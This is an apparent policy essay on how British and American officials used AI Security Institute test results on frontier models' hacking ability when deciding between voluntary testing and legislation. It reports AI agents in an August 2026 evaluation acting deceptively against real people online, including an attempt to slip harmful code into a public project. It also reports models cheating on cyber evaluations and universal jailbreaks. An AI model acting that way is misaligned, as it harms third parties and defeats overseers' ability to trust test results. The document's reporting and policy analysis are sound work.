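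No single doubling time would have been right for every purpose. In the summer, AISI returned to the question in *More compute, more capability*, giving the models more tokens. For models from the past year, the trend was about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens per task than with 2.5 million, which shortens the doubling time by three-eighths. Applied to the February estimate, that reduction would give about three months, though AISI fitted the two trends to different sets of models. The larger token budget also raised the best models' time horizon from roughly 2 hours to 14. Four months may therefore have been too long a doubling time for an attacker with the money and patience to use more tokens.

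### The case for the letter

The strongest point in the ministers' favour is that later results were more worrying than those they had. After its first report, AISI received a newer version of Mythos Preview that completed "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts and "Cooling Tower", which the earlier version had failed, in 3 of 10. The ministers had also predicted that other companies would follow. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 the week after the letter, and it completed "The Last Ones" in 3 of 10 attempts.

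AISI's first tests also understated the hacking ability of the model that Anthropic gave to its partners. In June, the research group Epoch AI reviewed the available public evidence. Its *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) explains that some early tests used a version about as good at hacking as GPT-5.5, while the partners had the stronger version that AISI tested later.

Epoch AI combined about fifteen sets of hacking tests into one index and compared Mythos Preview with the trend since early 2025. The partners' version of Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend, with a 90% confidence interval from 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was 3 months ahead. Most of the tests measure how well a model can exploit a weakness that someone has already found, and Epoch AI thought the jump in this skill was clear. The index includes AISI's exercises, so the review is only partly independent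 of AISI.

Epoch AI was less sure that Mythos Preview had made it easier to find new weaknesses. At 21 large organisations, reports of serious flaws were 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. A much better model could explain the rise, but so could greater spending. Anthropic had offered its partners up to $100 million of free use, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws if someone had spent as much on them. In curl, a widely used and heavily checked piece of software, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Kendall and Jarvis rightly wrote that AI was becoming capable of both finding and exploiting weaknesses, but the evidence that Mythos Preview had made a difference was much stronger for exploiting them.

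In July AISI was still noting the main caveat to its results, that its ranges had no active defenders. According to the list of posts on its blog, AISI also reported that month that it had found models cheating in all of its cyber evaluations, which is another reason not to rely on any one score.

Another defence is that AISI had already published the caveats on the Monday, and Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test* quoted them at length. But most company directors do not read AISI's blog, and an open letter from two ministers is meant to reach people who don't.

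The ministers also had to be brief. A letter to every board in the country can't go into token limits, and a confidence interval on ten attempts would have confused most readers. But brevity is a better reason for omitting the scores than for omitting the caveat. Kendall and Jarvis spent about 130 words on the government's own achievements and plans, including the claim that AISI is the most advanced body of its kind in any government. They could have written "AISI tested the model on networks that nobody was defending" in ten words. They could also have written "The length of hacking task that AI can complete is doubling about every five months" without using more words than they did on doubling times.

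The best defence of leaving out the caveats is probably that they would not have changed what a sensible company should do. AISI had drawn the same lesson from the same tests, and a firm with old software and weak passwords was in danger whether the doubling time was four months or eight. This defence works because the letter's advice was cheap to follow and useful anyway, but it would not have worked if ministers had used the same summary to justify something costly, such as banning a model. That decision would have depended heavily on whether well-defended systems were at risk.

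### What regulators and companies did

The government followed up quickly. On 22 April, in *Security Minister’s speech to CYBERUK 2026*, Jarvis (2026) announced £90 million for cyber resilience and a Cyber Resilience Pledge for large organisations. Companies that signed would promise to do the three things ministers had asked for in October 2025. Anthropic had announced Mythos only fifteen days earlier, so some of the £90 million package was probably already in preparation. Jarvis also said that Mythos had found thousands of previously unknown flaws in major operating systems. AISI's published results, which came from exercises and simulated networks, did not include that finding. Yet six days later Kendall told RUSI that Anthropic had announced that the model could discover new weaknesses, and that AISI had "tested and verified those claims".

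In May, a member of the House of Lords asked what the government was doing about AI and cyber attacks. In reply, Lloyd (2026), in *Cybersecurity*, listed the letter first among the government's specific measures, followed by the money, the pledge and a bill on cyber security, which was already in Parliament before the letter. Officials also tried out frontier models in the government's own cyber defence, and the UK government's *When AI Leaves the Lab* cites AISI's evaluations as part of the background.

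In May the FCA, which supervises the conduct of financial firms, issued a joint statement with the Bank of England and the Treasury. They told firms that current models could already do more than a skilled practitioner, faster and at lower cost. They did not mention undefended test networks. They asked firms to fix weaknesses faster and check their suppliers, but said they did not intend any of this as a new requirement.

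Two months later the Bank's governor, Andrew Bailey, answered questions from the chair of Parliament's Treasury Committee in a seven-page *Letter from the Governor to Dame Meg Hillier* (2026). Bailey restored the caveat, writing that success in simulated environments did not by itself show that models could reliably attack well-defended targets. He added that the models were expensive to use at scale and that companies restricted access to the most powerful ones. But he warned that these limits might not last and that firms should not treat frontier AI as a minor extension of the existing threat. The Bank planned to put more weight in its stress tests on attacks that hit many firms at once, and was considering whether to expect some firms to be able to rebuild vital systems from nothing.

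The Bank put its name to one text without the caveat and one with it, and called for action in both. The texts probably differed because the first was a notice telling firms what to do and the second was an answer to MPs, who might ask follow-up questions. Bailey's letter also shows that a caveat need not weaken a warning. The Bank did not depend on the ministers' summary, because its staff dealt directly with AISI and the NCSC. In May, an industry group that the Bank co-chairs brought both together with financial firms.

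There is much less evidence about ordinary companies. The pledge opened in July with 60 signatories, according to ITPro's *UK’s Cyber Resilience Pledge gathers momentum as 60 firms sign up*. RUSI's page on the same launch had a less favourable headline, *UK cyber pledge draws only a handful of top firms* (2026). An expert comment on that page described a familiar pattern in British cyber policy, in which poor take-up of a voluntary pledge gives the government its reason to regulate. Sixty is a small number for a letter addressed to every business leader in the country, but signatures are a poor measure of whether companies updated their software. Some firms may have acted on the letter without signing, and some signatories had probably met the pledge's conditions for years.

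In an essay on Britain's AI industry in *24 Months*, Kendall wrote that she had spent time with AISI's experts that year, and that its assessments had "only strengthened" her view that advanced AI matters to national security. A minister's own word is weak evidence that AISI influenced her at all, but she claims only that it strengthened a view she already held.

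## Britain's choice between voluntary AI testing and legislation

The April letter mostly asked companies to do what they should already have been doing. Compulsory testing of frontier models would be a much bigger decision, because it would put legal duties on a few powerful companies, most of them American. For now, these companies submit models to the AI Security Institute (AISI) voluntarily. AISI can't demand a model, and it can't stop a release if it finds something dangerous.

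Labour promised to change this before it won power in 2024. Its manifesto offered "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025) quoted that promise and complained that no bill had followed, and a year later there was still none. In the meantime, AISI had published a good deal of evidence, which ministers often cited. This evidence probably helped change how they talked about AI and may have changed some smaller policies, but there is little sign that it changed their minds about compulsory testing.

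### The Trends Report and its press release

The AI Security Institute (AISI) published its first *Frontier AI Trends Report* on 18 December 2025, drawing on two years of tests. It called the report a snapshot of its work and hoped it would promote a shared understanding of where AI stood. The UK government said in its press release, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, that the report was "not intended to make policy recommendations", so someone else would have to tell ministers what the findings meant for policy.

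AISI's Frontier AI Trends Report puts capabilities before safeguards. techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report* lists the report's findings in order: systems that match or beat human experts, then safeguards, early forms of autonomous behaviour, effects on society, and the progress of open-source models, which anyone can download. The press release instead opens with safeguards and mentions the speed of AI progress only several paragraphs later.

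The wording changed too. In techUK's summary, safeguards "have improved, but vulnerabilities remain". In the press release, safeguards are improving, and "while every system tested remains vulnerable to some form of bypass", huge strides are being made. Both versions include the good news and the bad, but in the press release the finding that AISI's testers got past the protections of every system they tried appears in a subordinate clause between two statements of progress.

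As evidence of progress, the press release cites the time AISI's testers needed to find a universal jailbreak, a general way of getting round a model's safety rules. It rose from minutes to several hours between two generations of models, roughly a 40-fold improvement. If the first took ten minutes, the second took a little under seven hours. A minister could therefore hear that protection had become 40 times better, or that a skilled team could still defeat it in a working day. The first summary supports relying on companies' voluntary efforts, which would be harder to defend after hearing the second.

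AISI also found that protection varied substantially between developers. This may matter more for legislation than either version of the jailbreak result, since a law would be aimed mainly at the company with the weakest safeguards, and one impressive improvement isn't evidence about that company. The press release mentions the variation only briefly, and it omits AISI's finding that open-source models were only about four to eight months behind the best closed ones. That finding could support either side. Compulsory tests would be less useful if a similar model was soon free to download, but a government might also want to make better use of the months before that happened.

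On autonomy, the House of Lords Library quotes AISI's finding that some of the capabilities a model would need to evade human control were improving. The press release instead called these "early signs of capabilities linked to autonomy", seen only in controlled experiments. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reports that Jade Leung, AISI's chief technology officer, told reporters more bluntly that AI development "continues to be very, very fast".

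The government did not hide the results. Its press release gives the main scores for hacking and software, and says that AI systems now help non-experts with laboratory work that used to be beyond them. A whole paragraph explains that these were controlled tests, not a forecast or an assessment of real-world risk. The government wanted to reassure people in December, and it kept the caveats that made AI look less dangerous. Its April letter, which was meant to alarm company boards, left out the caveat about undefended networks. Two documents are too few to establish a habit, but the government may keep or drop caveats depending on whether they help its message.

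The report made no recommendation, but the UK government described its existing policy in a factsheet issued the same day, so anyone who read both got the evidence along with a response the government had already chosen. The factsheet, *AI Security Institute* (2025), said the report would "be used to inform policy decisions". It then described the current approach, in which existing regulators deal with AI in context "rather than adopting rigid, one-size-fits-all rules".

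### Who decides what counts as a gap

Ministers have never ruled out a law. In March 2026 Narayan, the AI minister, told Parliament that the government would legislate on AI where needed, but "on the basis of evidence where any serious gaps exist". It is unclear who was supposed to look for these gaps, although the statement sounds like an invitation to AISI to do so.

In 2023 a Commons committee asked for an analysis of gaps in AI regulation. In February 2026 Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, asked Narayan whether anyone had completed it. He replied that he had not seen a single analysis of that kind, according to the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Uncorrected oral evidence* (2026). He could not say whether regulators outside his department had checked their own areas. The one gap he named was that some chatbots fell outside the Online Safety Act,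 the main law on harmful material online, and ministers were taking powers to bring them in. Narayan traced this to conversations in Parliament and said that meeting bereaved parents had made him want to move fast, but he did not mention a test result.

Onwurah then cited the Trends Report's finding that AISI had got past the safeguards of every system, and asked Narayan whether he was confident that Britain could cope. He said he would never be so complacent as to claim deep confidence. Most of his answer was about the quality of AISI rather than the weakness in the companies' products. He praised the institute's staff and its unrivalled access to models, and saw no reason to reform it, though he would keep the question under review.

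Peers got a similar reply a week later, when Baroness Jones asked what AISI could do if it discovered something really dangerous. Emran Mian, the science department's most senior civil servant, said working with the companies had been very successful and that they strengthened their models in response to AISI's advice. He said much of that conversation had to be private because it involved classified or commercially sensitive material. He named no power to block a model. Liz Kendall, then technology secretary, confirmed that the plan was to deal with problems case by case (the Science and Technology Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2026)).

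A test can show a gap in the law only if someone has said what the law should achieve. AISI can report that its staff broke a model's safeguards in seven hours, but judging whether seven hours is good enough requires a standard, and ministers had not set one. When a Commons committee called for an AI bill in November, the first of the ten weaknesses it listed was the lack of definitions of unacceptable harm and of risk thresholds, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*. Several of the others were missing legal powers to access models, require incident reports and halt unsafe releases, which can be identified without testing a model.

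If "gap" means a missing power, there was evidence of one from the start. If it means harm that existing law failed to prevent, as it did with chatbots, the government has to wait until somebody is hurt. Ministers choose which meaning to use, and that choice probably matters more than how an official words a paragraph about jailbreaks.

### Narayan's case for voluntary testing

Narayan gave his fullest defence of the voluntary system in July, in the Business and Trade Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026). He said the outcome mattered, and under this system Britain could examine frontier models before release. No other country except the United States could do this with the closed models of Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI, he said, and to his knowledge none had gained access by passing a law. He said Britain had earned its access by employing people the companies wanted to work with. He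 was "not at all ruling out" a statute but wanted to know what it would improve.

This argument is serious because Parliament can't easily compel a company in California to hand over a model that it hasn't yet offered to anyone in Britain, and a company that resents the demand might give AISI only the legal minimum. Narayan also pointed to capable Chinese models that anyone can download and that Britain can't recall by law. His department's press release had left out this open-source finding.

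The weak point is the quality of the access. Charlie Maynard, an MP on the committee, said that AISI had been unable to verify the final safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and that a compressed testing window had left it with only interim results on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Narayan disputed this, spoke of a "pretty full set of evaluations" and offered the committee more detail. They may both be right, since AISI could have run many tests and still lacked time for the one that mattered. But if the companies set the timetable, a law might remove that limit. Maynard also asked whether Britain could stop a release, and Narayan replied that "we cannot stop those models".

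The government has found legal threats useful elsewhere. Kendall told peers in March that when Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company, broke British law, ministers backed the regulator Ofcom to use its full powers, and that Grok then changed. Those powers included fines of up to a tenth of relevant worldwide revenue and measures to make the service unavailable in Britain. Ofcom was acting against a product already on sale, which is easier than getting access to an unreleased one. Still, a law could make access to the British market depend on testing, and a company would then have to decide whether to accept testing in order to sell there.

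Maynard also put to the minister a set of scenarios for 2030 prepared by AISI, the science department and outside experts. He read out the document's conclusion that AI "could cause serious, potentially even existential harms, without government intervention". Narayan answered that existential risk belonged to one of several scenarios and had a low probability, but that he took it seriously because the harm would be so great. He said the right response was to understand the models deeply, invest in AI on a matching scale and make society more resilient. Lost caveats or bad phrasing probably don't explain this answer, because the warning reached him almost intact, including the words "government intervention". He took intervention to mean something other than regulation.

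### The August 2026 disclosure

Three weeks after that hearing, the AI Security Institute (AISI) had an incident of its own. On 28 July its security staff noticed unusual data leaving a research system during a routine hacking evaluation. They found that some of the AI agents under test had been acting against real people and organisations on the live internet. AISI published its *Incident Report* (2026) about a week later.

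AISI's staff had run the exercise 122 times with seven models. They found 19 actions that went beyond the task, spread across 10 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. In the most serious case, an agent tried to deceive someone into accepting harmful code for a public software project. That person refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

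The behaviour occurred in ten of the 122 runs, or about 8%. Mythos 5 accounted for nine of its 43 runs, about one in five, and GPT-5.6 Sol for one of its 35. Neither rate is reliable, because the runs weren't independent. Later agents found and used material that an earlier one had left online. AISI said it could not yet tell how likely such behaviour was elsewhere.

AISI acknowledged that it was partly responsible. Its staff had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the companies' filters against misuse. In a number of runs, they had set the task up wrongly, so that the agent believed it could not be solved within the rules. They had not told the agents to leave real people alone, and they did not monitor the evaluation as it ran. AISI also admitted that it had not reconsidered the risks of open internet access quickly enough as models improved. It did not think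 these faults explained all of the misbehaviour, because some agents misbehaved even when they had what they needed to solve the task properly.

In the few sentences The Indian Express quoted, Narayan said two leading models "took deliberate, deceptive actions they had not been asked to take". He said the actions failed, AISI "caught it and stopped it quickly", and the public could not access the versions involved. He added that it was vital for Britain to have a world-leading organisation to test AI.

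The quoted statement is more alarming about the models than AISI's account, and more reassuring about the institute. "Deliberate" is a stronger word than the evidence supports, because AISI wrote of "potentially deceptive" behaviours and could not be certain when an agent understood that it was acting in the real world. AISI did contain the incident within about an hour of discovering it, but the behaviour had begun three days earlier, on 25 July. "The actions failed" is true of the most serious ones, but AISI reported that some others had a limited effect. The statement also omits the errors in the set-up and AISI's observation that the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases.

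All these changes suit a minister who is defending the present system, although a press statement has to be short and AISI's full account was already public. The changes make the models sound more dangerous and the testers more capable, so a reader would naturally conclude that Britain needs AISI. A reader of AISI's own report might also conclude that somebody should be supervising AISI.

The incident isn't a straightforward argument for compulsory testing either. A law requiring tests before release would mean more exercises like the one that went wrong. The models were in a laboratory, in a configuration that no customer could buy, so the danger arose during testing, before the public release that such a law is meant to make safe. The committee that asked for a bill in November seems to have recognised this, since it wanted safeguards to apply while companies are still developing and testing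 a system.

### From "where needed" to "wherever necessary"

That summer OpenAI and Anthropic also disclosed that models had broken into other organisations' systems during testing. When Reuters asked Narayan about regulation in early August, he said that if "the right mechanism and lever changes in time", the government would of course look at it. ITPro's *Reports* also quotes him warning against "obsessing only with the mechanism". He had told MPs much the same in July.

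In September the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from AISI. A government spokesperson responded that AISI was still working closely with Anthropic and had just tested OpenAI's most powerful model before release. The spokesperson also promised policy decisions "grounded in the evidence" (LBC's *PM acknowledges AI 'risks'*). If Britain's access to models was the reason not to legislate, losing some of it ought to have counted as evidence for legislating, although a British law could have done little about the Trump administration, which had been restricting foreign testers' access.

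Pressure for a law was growing in Parliament. Onwurah wrote to Narayan on 4 September to ask whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient after the OpenAI incident (the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026)). The Joint Committee on Human Rights called for an AI bill, and the government rejected the idea of an emergency "kill switch", according to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced a bill drafted by the campaign group ControlAI to ban artificial superintelligence (Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026)). The bill didn't have the government's support, without which bills from individual MPs rarely become law.

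Narayan announced the government's response on 12 October. Three ministers would lead the use of frontier AI to find weaknesses in government systems. AISI and the National Cyber Security Centre would help work out how to contain incidents involving AI agents. Ministers would also seek changes to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was already in Parliament, so that serious AI incidents and near misses could be identified and reported. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* adds that AISI had resumed testing models it had been unable to get from the United States.

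Narayan said in the speech, "We will legislate wherever necessary." In March he had promised to legislate "where needed". Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches technology and society, pointed out in ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* that the plans contained no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers. Even incident reporting was only under consideration, and it might apply to the operators of essential services that were attacked rather than to the companies whose models carried out the attack.

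Incident reporting is the policy AISI is most likely to have influenced. Its staff had just given an open account of a near miss in their own test, and within ten weeks ministers proposed collecting more such accounts. But OpenAI and Anthropic had made similar disclosures first, and Onwurah had asked about reporting requirements with OpenAI's incident in mind, so the measure would have made sense even if AISI's test had gone perfectly.

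By the end of November, Andy Burnham had prioritised international principles. The four guardrails he wants other countries to accept would require human control over AI, openness about risks, independent checks on developers and protection against misuse. At home, according to 10 Downing Street, he "asked the AI companies to be transparent" and offered them AISI's help with evaluating their models. He also promised to pass the cyber security bill, which would tighten the rules for essential services and extend them to data centres. None of the measures he announced would require developers to submit models for testing.

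There is a good case for seeking an international agreement first. The companies are abroad, their models cross borders, and an agreement that included the United States would achieve far more than a British statute. But Burnham told MPs that waiting for the G20 summit in November 2027 would be too late, and he could start on a domestic law without other countries' agreement.

The letter from AISI's directors also makes the test of "evidence of serious gaps" harder to defend. They wrote that there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems, The Straits Times reported. UA.News' *British PM to create AI committee*, relaying Politico, reports a further warning, that AI might show signs of improving itself without human involvement only once the process was under way. If that is right, a government that waits for evidence may get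 it too late to act on it. Burnham took the warning seriously enough to read parts of the letter to MPs, and then chose a diplomatic response. The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* quotes the commentator Tom Ough, who thought it had taken both the letter and the cyber attack on the pensions department to get Burnham "truly exercised".

### Advisers who also run the tests

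In February 2025 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said that AISI's staff were scientists and "not politicians – nor should they be" (*Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*). Six months later the government gave Leung a second job as the Prime Minister's AI adviser. She would split her time between No 10 and AISI, and report directly to the Prime Minister and the technology secretary, according to the UK government's *Appointment of Jade Leung as the Prime Minister's AI adviser* (2025). The new job included helping Britain to "unlock the benefits" of AI. The press release for the Trends Report that December quoted her under both titles.

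Henry de Zoete had advised Rishi Sunak on AI in Downing Street, and by September 2026 he was director of AISI. An AISI page had earlier listed a former intelligence official as interim director. De Zoete and his fellow director, Nate Burnikell, signed the November letter to Burnham. Matt Clifford, who had been the Prime Minister's AI adviser, took a global lobbying role at Anthropic while he was chair of ARIA, a public agency that funds ambitious research. He intended to keep the ARIA post.

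Closeness has advantages. An adviser who helped to run the tests knows how much to trust a score and can say so directly. The advice also arrives quickly. Burnham was quoting the directors' letter to MPs the day after they sent it. People who have worked in Downing Street also know what advice a prime minister can use, which many good scientists don't.

Having an expert adviser with direct access to the minister doesn't guarantee accuracy, though. Leung was advising both the Prime Minister and Kendall in spring 2026, when Kendall gave a speech that applied the doubling time from hacking tests to AI in general. Perhaps nobody showed Leung the speech. But Leung's access didn't prevent the mistake, so the benefit of having such an adviser may be smaller than it looks.

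The bigger problem is the loss of a second opinion. If the person who explains the results also helped to produce them, nobody present has much reason to ask whether the tests were any good, or whether AISI is the right body to run them. After the August incident, AISI said it would work with METR on an independent review, which suggests that it saw the problem. AISI's interests in legislation are hard to judge, because compulsory testing could give it far more power but could also damage the relationships with companies that it relies on now. What Leung or de Zoete told ministers about a testing law is not public, so any claim about its effect on policy is a guess.

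Clifford's case is a more ordinary conflict of interest. Onwurah called the conflict "clear" in her September letter, because ARIA invests public money in research that often involves AI. She asked what assessment the government had made before agreeing that he could hold both posts, and what would stop commercially valuable information from passing between them. She didn't accuse him of misusing anything. But a former adviser knows which arguments work on ministers, and Anthropic has an interest in how Britain regulates it.

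Parliament could supply the missing second opinion if it could question the testers. The Business and Trade Committee asked to meet AISI in July, the same month Narayan offered the committee more detail on the evaluations. Its chair, Liam Byrne, complained in a letter to de Zoete on 7 September that the request had gone unconfirmed for almost two months, and that AISI had then proposed a date in the party conference recess, when MPs would be away (Byrne (2026), in *Business and Trade Committee meeting*). AISI had spent part of that time dealing with a security incident, and the delay may only have been a scheduling problem. Still, a committee examining AI policy spent the summer hearing about AISI's work from ministers, while the Prime Minister had an adviser who worked at AISI.

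The committee that called for a bill in November wanted ministers to decide what risks society should accept, AISI to supply the technical evidence, and a new regulator to enforce the rules. A year earlier, LabourList had published a proposal to make AISI itself the regulator. Burnham has so far adopted neither proposal, but he has given AISI a larger role in policy. Before the next G20 meeting, in Miami, AISI is due to publish details of new international standards for governments to discuss.

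## The US executive order on testing frontier models, May–June 2026

While British ministers were defending voluntary testing, the Trump administration was trying to set up its own voluntary scheme. In spring 2026 White House officials drafted an executive order that would have let federal agencies examine the most capable models for up to 90 days before a wider release. President Trump was due to sign it on 21 May with technology executives present, but he called off the ceremony a few hours beforehand. On 2 June he signed a nearly identical order that cut the limit to 30 days.

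Both texts are public, so anyone can see what changed in those twelve days. But most of what reporters know about the conversations in between comes from anonymous sources, including some officials who had just lost an argument.

### The warnings in April

Vice President JD Vance played down AI safety in February 2025, telling a summit in Paris that "the AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety" (quoted in Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*). Ramkumar, Schwartz and Andrews (2026), in *How Anthropic’s Mythos threw the White House AI strategy into chaos*, reported for the Wall Street Journal that a White House briefing on the newest models had since helped to alarm him. They do not name who gave the briefing or describe the evidence in it.

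After the briefing, Vance held a call with the heads of the biggest AI companies, including Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk. Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, also took part. According to unnamed people familiar with the call, Vance said that models such as Claude Mythos Preview put small-town banks, hospitals and water plants at risk of attacks that local governments weren't equipped to handle.

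The date of the call limits what Vance could have known. Ramkumar and colleagues put it in April. Reuters' *Vance, Bessent questioned tech giants on AI security before Anthropic's Mythos release* (2026), which relays a CNBC report, describes a call about a week before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April. The lists of participants differ slightly, but this was probably the same call, since Vance and his colleagues rarely spoke to so many chief executives at once. If so, Vance was worried before Anthropic had said anything publicly about the model.

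On the day of the announcement, Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, called the heads of large banks to the Treasury. Unnamed sources in Bloomberg Government's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026) said the two wanted to make sure that banks knew about the risks from Mythos and similar models and were taking precautions. The chiefs of Bank of America, Citigroup, Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley and Wells Fargo attended, according to OODA Loop. Kevin Hassett, Trump's economic adviser, confirmed the meeting on television and said the bankers had been in town that day anyway (Claims Journal's *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026)).

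Ten days later Amodei met Bessent and Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff. Anthropic was then fighting the government in court because the Pentagon had declared it a supply-chain risk after a dispute over military use of its models. A Trump adviser quoted in Axios' *Bessent and Wiles met Anthropic's Amodei in sign of thaw* said Wiles's job was to hear Amodei out and decide what was nonsense. The White House called the meeting productive. Trump said "I have no idea" when reporters asked him about it (Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Meeting Was Productive, White House Says* (2026)).

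### Government tests or the company's word

None of these accounts mentions a government test result. GZERO Media reported that CISA, the government's main cyber defence agency, had no access to the model, and the Treasury was still hoping for access when Bessent met Amodei. AISI published its results on 13 April, after the bank meeting and probably after Vance's call.

AISI may have shared its findings with Washington earlier, and CAISI may have had its own results, since it had testing agreements with the leading developers. But on the public evidence, the first warnings probably relied mainly on what Anthropic had told officials about its own product. Politico quoted an official as saying the administration had known about Mythos since February, according to The Daily Beast's *Secret White House Rift Leaks After Trump’s Sudden U-Turn*.

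A former federal official quoted in CyberScoop's *Trump postpones executive order focused on AI security* said that intelligence agencies had been able to look at earlier models, but with "a lot of hand holding" and companies' own explanations of what the models would do. The official said the new order was meant to change that, because the government now felt ready to test models without the companies' help.

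Anthropic had more to gain from being believed than in 2023, when its contractor carried test tubes into a White House building. Most agencies wanted to use the model that frightened officials, which gave the company a way back into a government that was treating it as a security risk. "They're using this Mythos cyber weapon to find friendly ears in the government," one official complained to Axios. David Sacks, a long-standing critic of Anthropic who had until recently been Trump's AI adviser, said people should ask whether the warning was a tactic but should also "take this seriously" (PBS). The suspicion was reasonable in early April but became harder to sustain after AISI watched the model complete a simulated attack on a company network. Bessent had already warned the banks by then.

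### Writing the draft

The national cyber director's office had been discussing a framework under which the Pentagon would test AI systems before federal, state and local governments used them. One of the two sources in Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* said the discussions began before the release of Mythos.

In early May Hassett said future models might go through a process "just like an FDA drug". Wiles, Sacks and others quickly played this down, and Hassett then said nobody wanted a giant new bureaucracy. Officials also disagreed about whether the Commerce Department or the national security agencies should do the testing, and Trump's trip to Beijing took up part of the month (Axios' *AI executive action stalled by infighting* (2026)).

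Bessent and Cairncross meanwhile competed for control of the response, which the White House had assigned to Cairncross. *Scott Bessent has been raising the alarm on AI policy* (Cai, Sakellariadis and colleagues, 2026) cites unnamed officials who said that Bessent thought Cairncross was moving too slowly to protect banks and infrastructure, and that the two disagreed about who was responsible for what. Cairncross believed the Treasury had become too involved. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* reported in June that the dispute grew worse after the order.

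The draft put Bessent's department, the Treasury, in charge of a clearinghouse where companies and agencies would coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of fixes, with Cairncross among those consulted. An industry source told Axios it was unclear what expertise the Treasury had in this area. Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026), in *AI Governance by Phone Call*, suggest that Bessent's large part in the policy may explain the choice. That seems likely, since no test of Mythos could have shown which department should coordinate the repairs.

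Gizmodo's *Here’s the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* contains the full draft. Most of it told agencies to improve the government's own cyber defences. The testing scheme took up one section, and would have worked as follows:

1. Within 60 days, agencies would create a classified benchmark, a secret set of tests of a model's hacking ability.
2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and defence, would decide which models were capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".
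3. A developer could ask whether its model counted and, if so, give the government access for up to 90 days.
4. The developer and the government would then choose "trusted partners", who would get the model early to find and fix weaknesses in vital systems.

Developers could decline to take part. The draft also stated that nothing in the section authorised requiring a licence or any other permission to release a model.

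In the draft, the 90 days came before release to the trusted partners, who would have had the model before the public did. A developer that used the full 90 days might therefore have waited considerably longer than that to sell its model. The draft set no minimum, so a developer could also have offered a week. Many news reports instead described the 90 days as a period before public release.

Vance's April warning may have influenced the draft's wording. He had spoken of small-town banks, hospitals and water plants, and the draft offered help to "rural hospitals, community banks, and local utilities". These are common examples in American cyber policy, so the match doesn't prove that the drafters drew on his remarks. But it suggests that officials' descriptions of the danger in April were still shaping the policy in May.

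### The cancelled signing

By then Sacks had left his job as AI adviser, but he co-chaired the president's council of science and technology advisers. In the week of the signing, three officials who had worked on the draft briefed him: Cairncross, the science adviser Michael Kratsios and Will Scharf, the White House staff secretary, who manages the papers that go to the president. Sacks told them he could accept the order but wanted a shorter testing period, according to a source in *Silicon override* (2026), a reprinted Washington Post report.

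Wendler, Nickel and colleagues (2026) reported in *Trump’s big AI order could land as soon as Thursday* that companies began to receive details on the night of Tuesday 19 May. Sacks started to raise concerns on Wednesday night. On Thursday morning he telephoned Trump "unbeknownst to anybody, his own staff included", according to a senior White House official quoted by Cai, Haslett and Wendler (2026) in *Trump yanked AI order after David Sacks raised industry concerns*. Some of the invited executives were already on their way to Washington. Trump told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects" of the order and did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China.

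Musk's role is much less clear. Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) reports that Musk, Sacks and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta all spoke to Trump between Wednesday night and Thursday morning. The Post also reported that Musk and Zuckerberg were among those who helped persuade him. Musk called this false. He wrote that he still did not know what was in the order, and that "the President only spoke to me after declining to sign". Meta said Zuckerberg's call also came after Trump had declined to sign (Gulf News' *Who killed Trump's AI order?*).

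Both men had reason to play down their influence, but the timing in the Post's report supports them. One of its sources said the calls with Musk and Zuckerberg came on Thursday afternoon, but Trump had announced the postponement that morning. The same source said Trump told his staff after the calls that the order could not go ahead. Musk may therefore have made Trump more determined without changing his mind.

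Sacks's role is better supported, because a senior official and two other people described it to Politico. But several news organisations may have been talking to the same few people, and an official who had failed to get an order signed had an obvious reason to blame an ambush. Four people also told Politico that the delay was partly because several chief executives couldn't attend at such short notice. One Axios source said Trump "just hates regulation", so he may not have needed much persuading.

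### Sacks's arguments and the officials' answers

Sacks objected to the drawbacks he saw in the testing scheme, but he did not deny that Mythos was dangerous. In a June television interview reported in Fox Business' *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*, he described it as "at the level of a cyber weapon". The table lists the arguments he reportedly made to Trump and the replies officials gave to reporters or during the dispute. It is unclear whether Trump heard any of these replies before he decided.

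| Sacks's argument | Officials' answer | What the draft contained |
|---|---|---|
| A voluntary review would become compulsory in practice | The order only asked, and the companies had agreed to take part | A statement that the section authorised no licensing |
| Reviews would slow American companies and help China | Without reviews, China could use the new models to attack the United States | Access for up to 90 days, with no minimum |
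| Companies would have to hold back small updates | Minor updates would face no delay | No exemption for updates |
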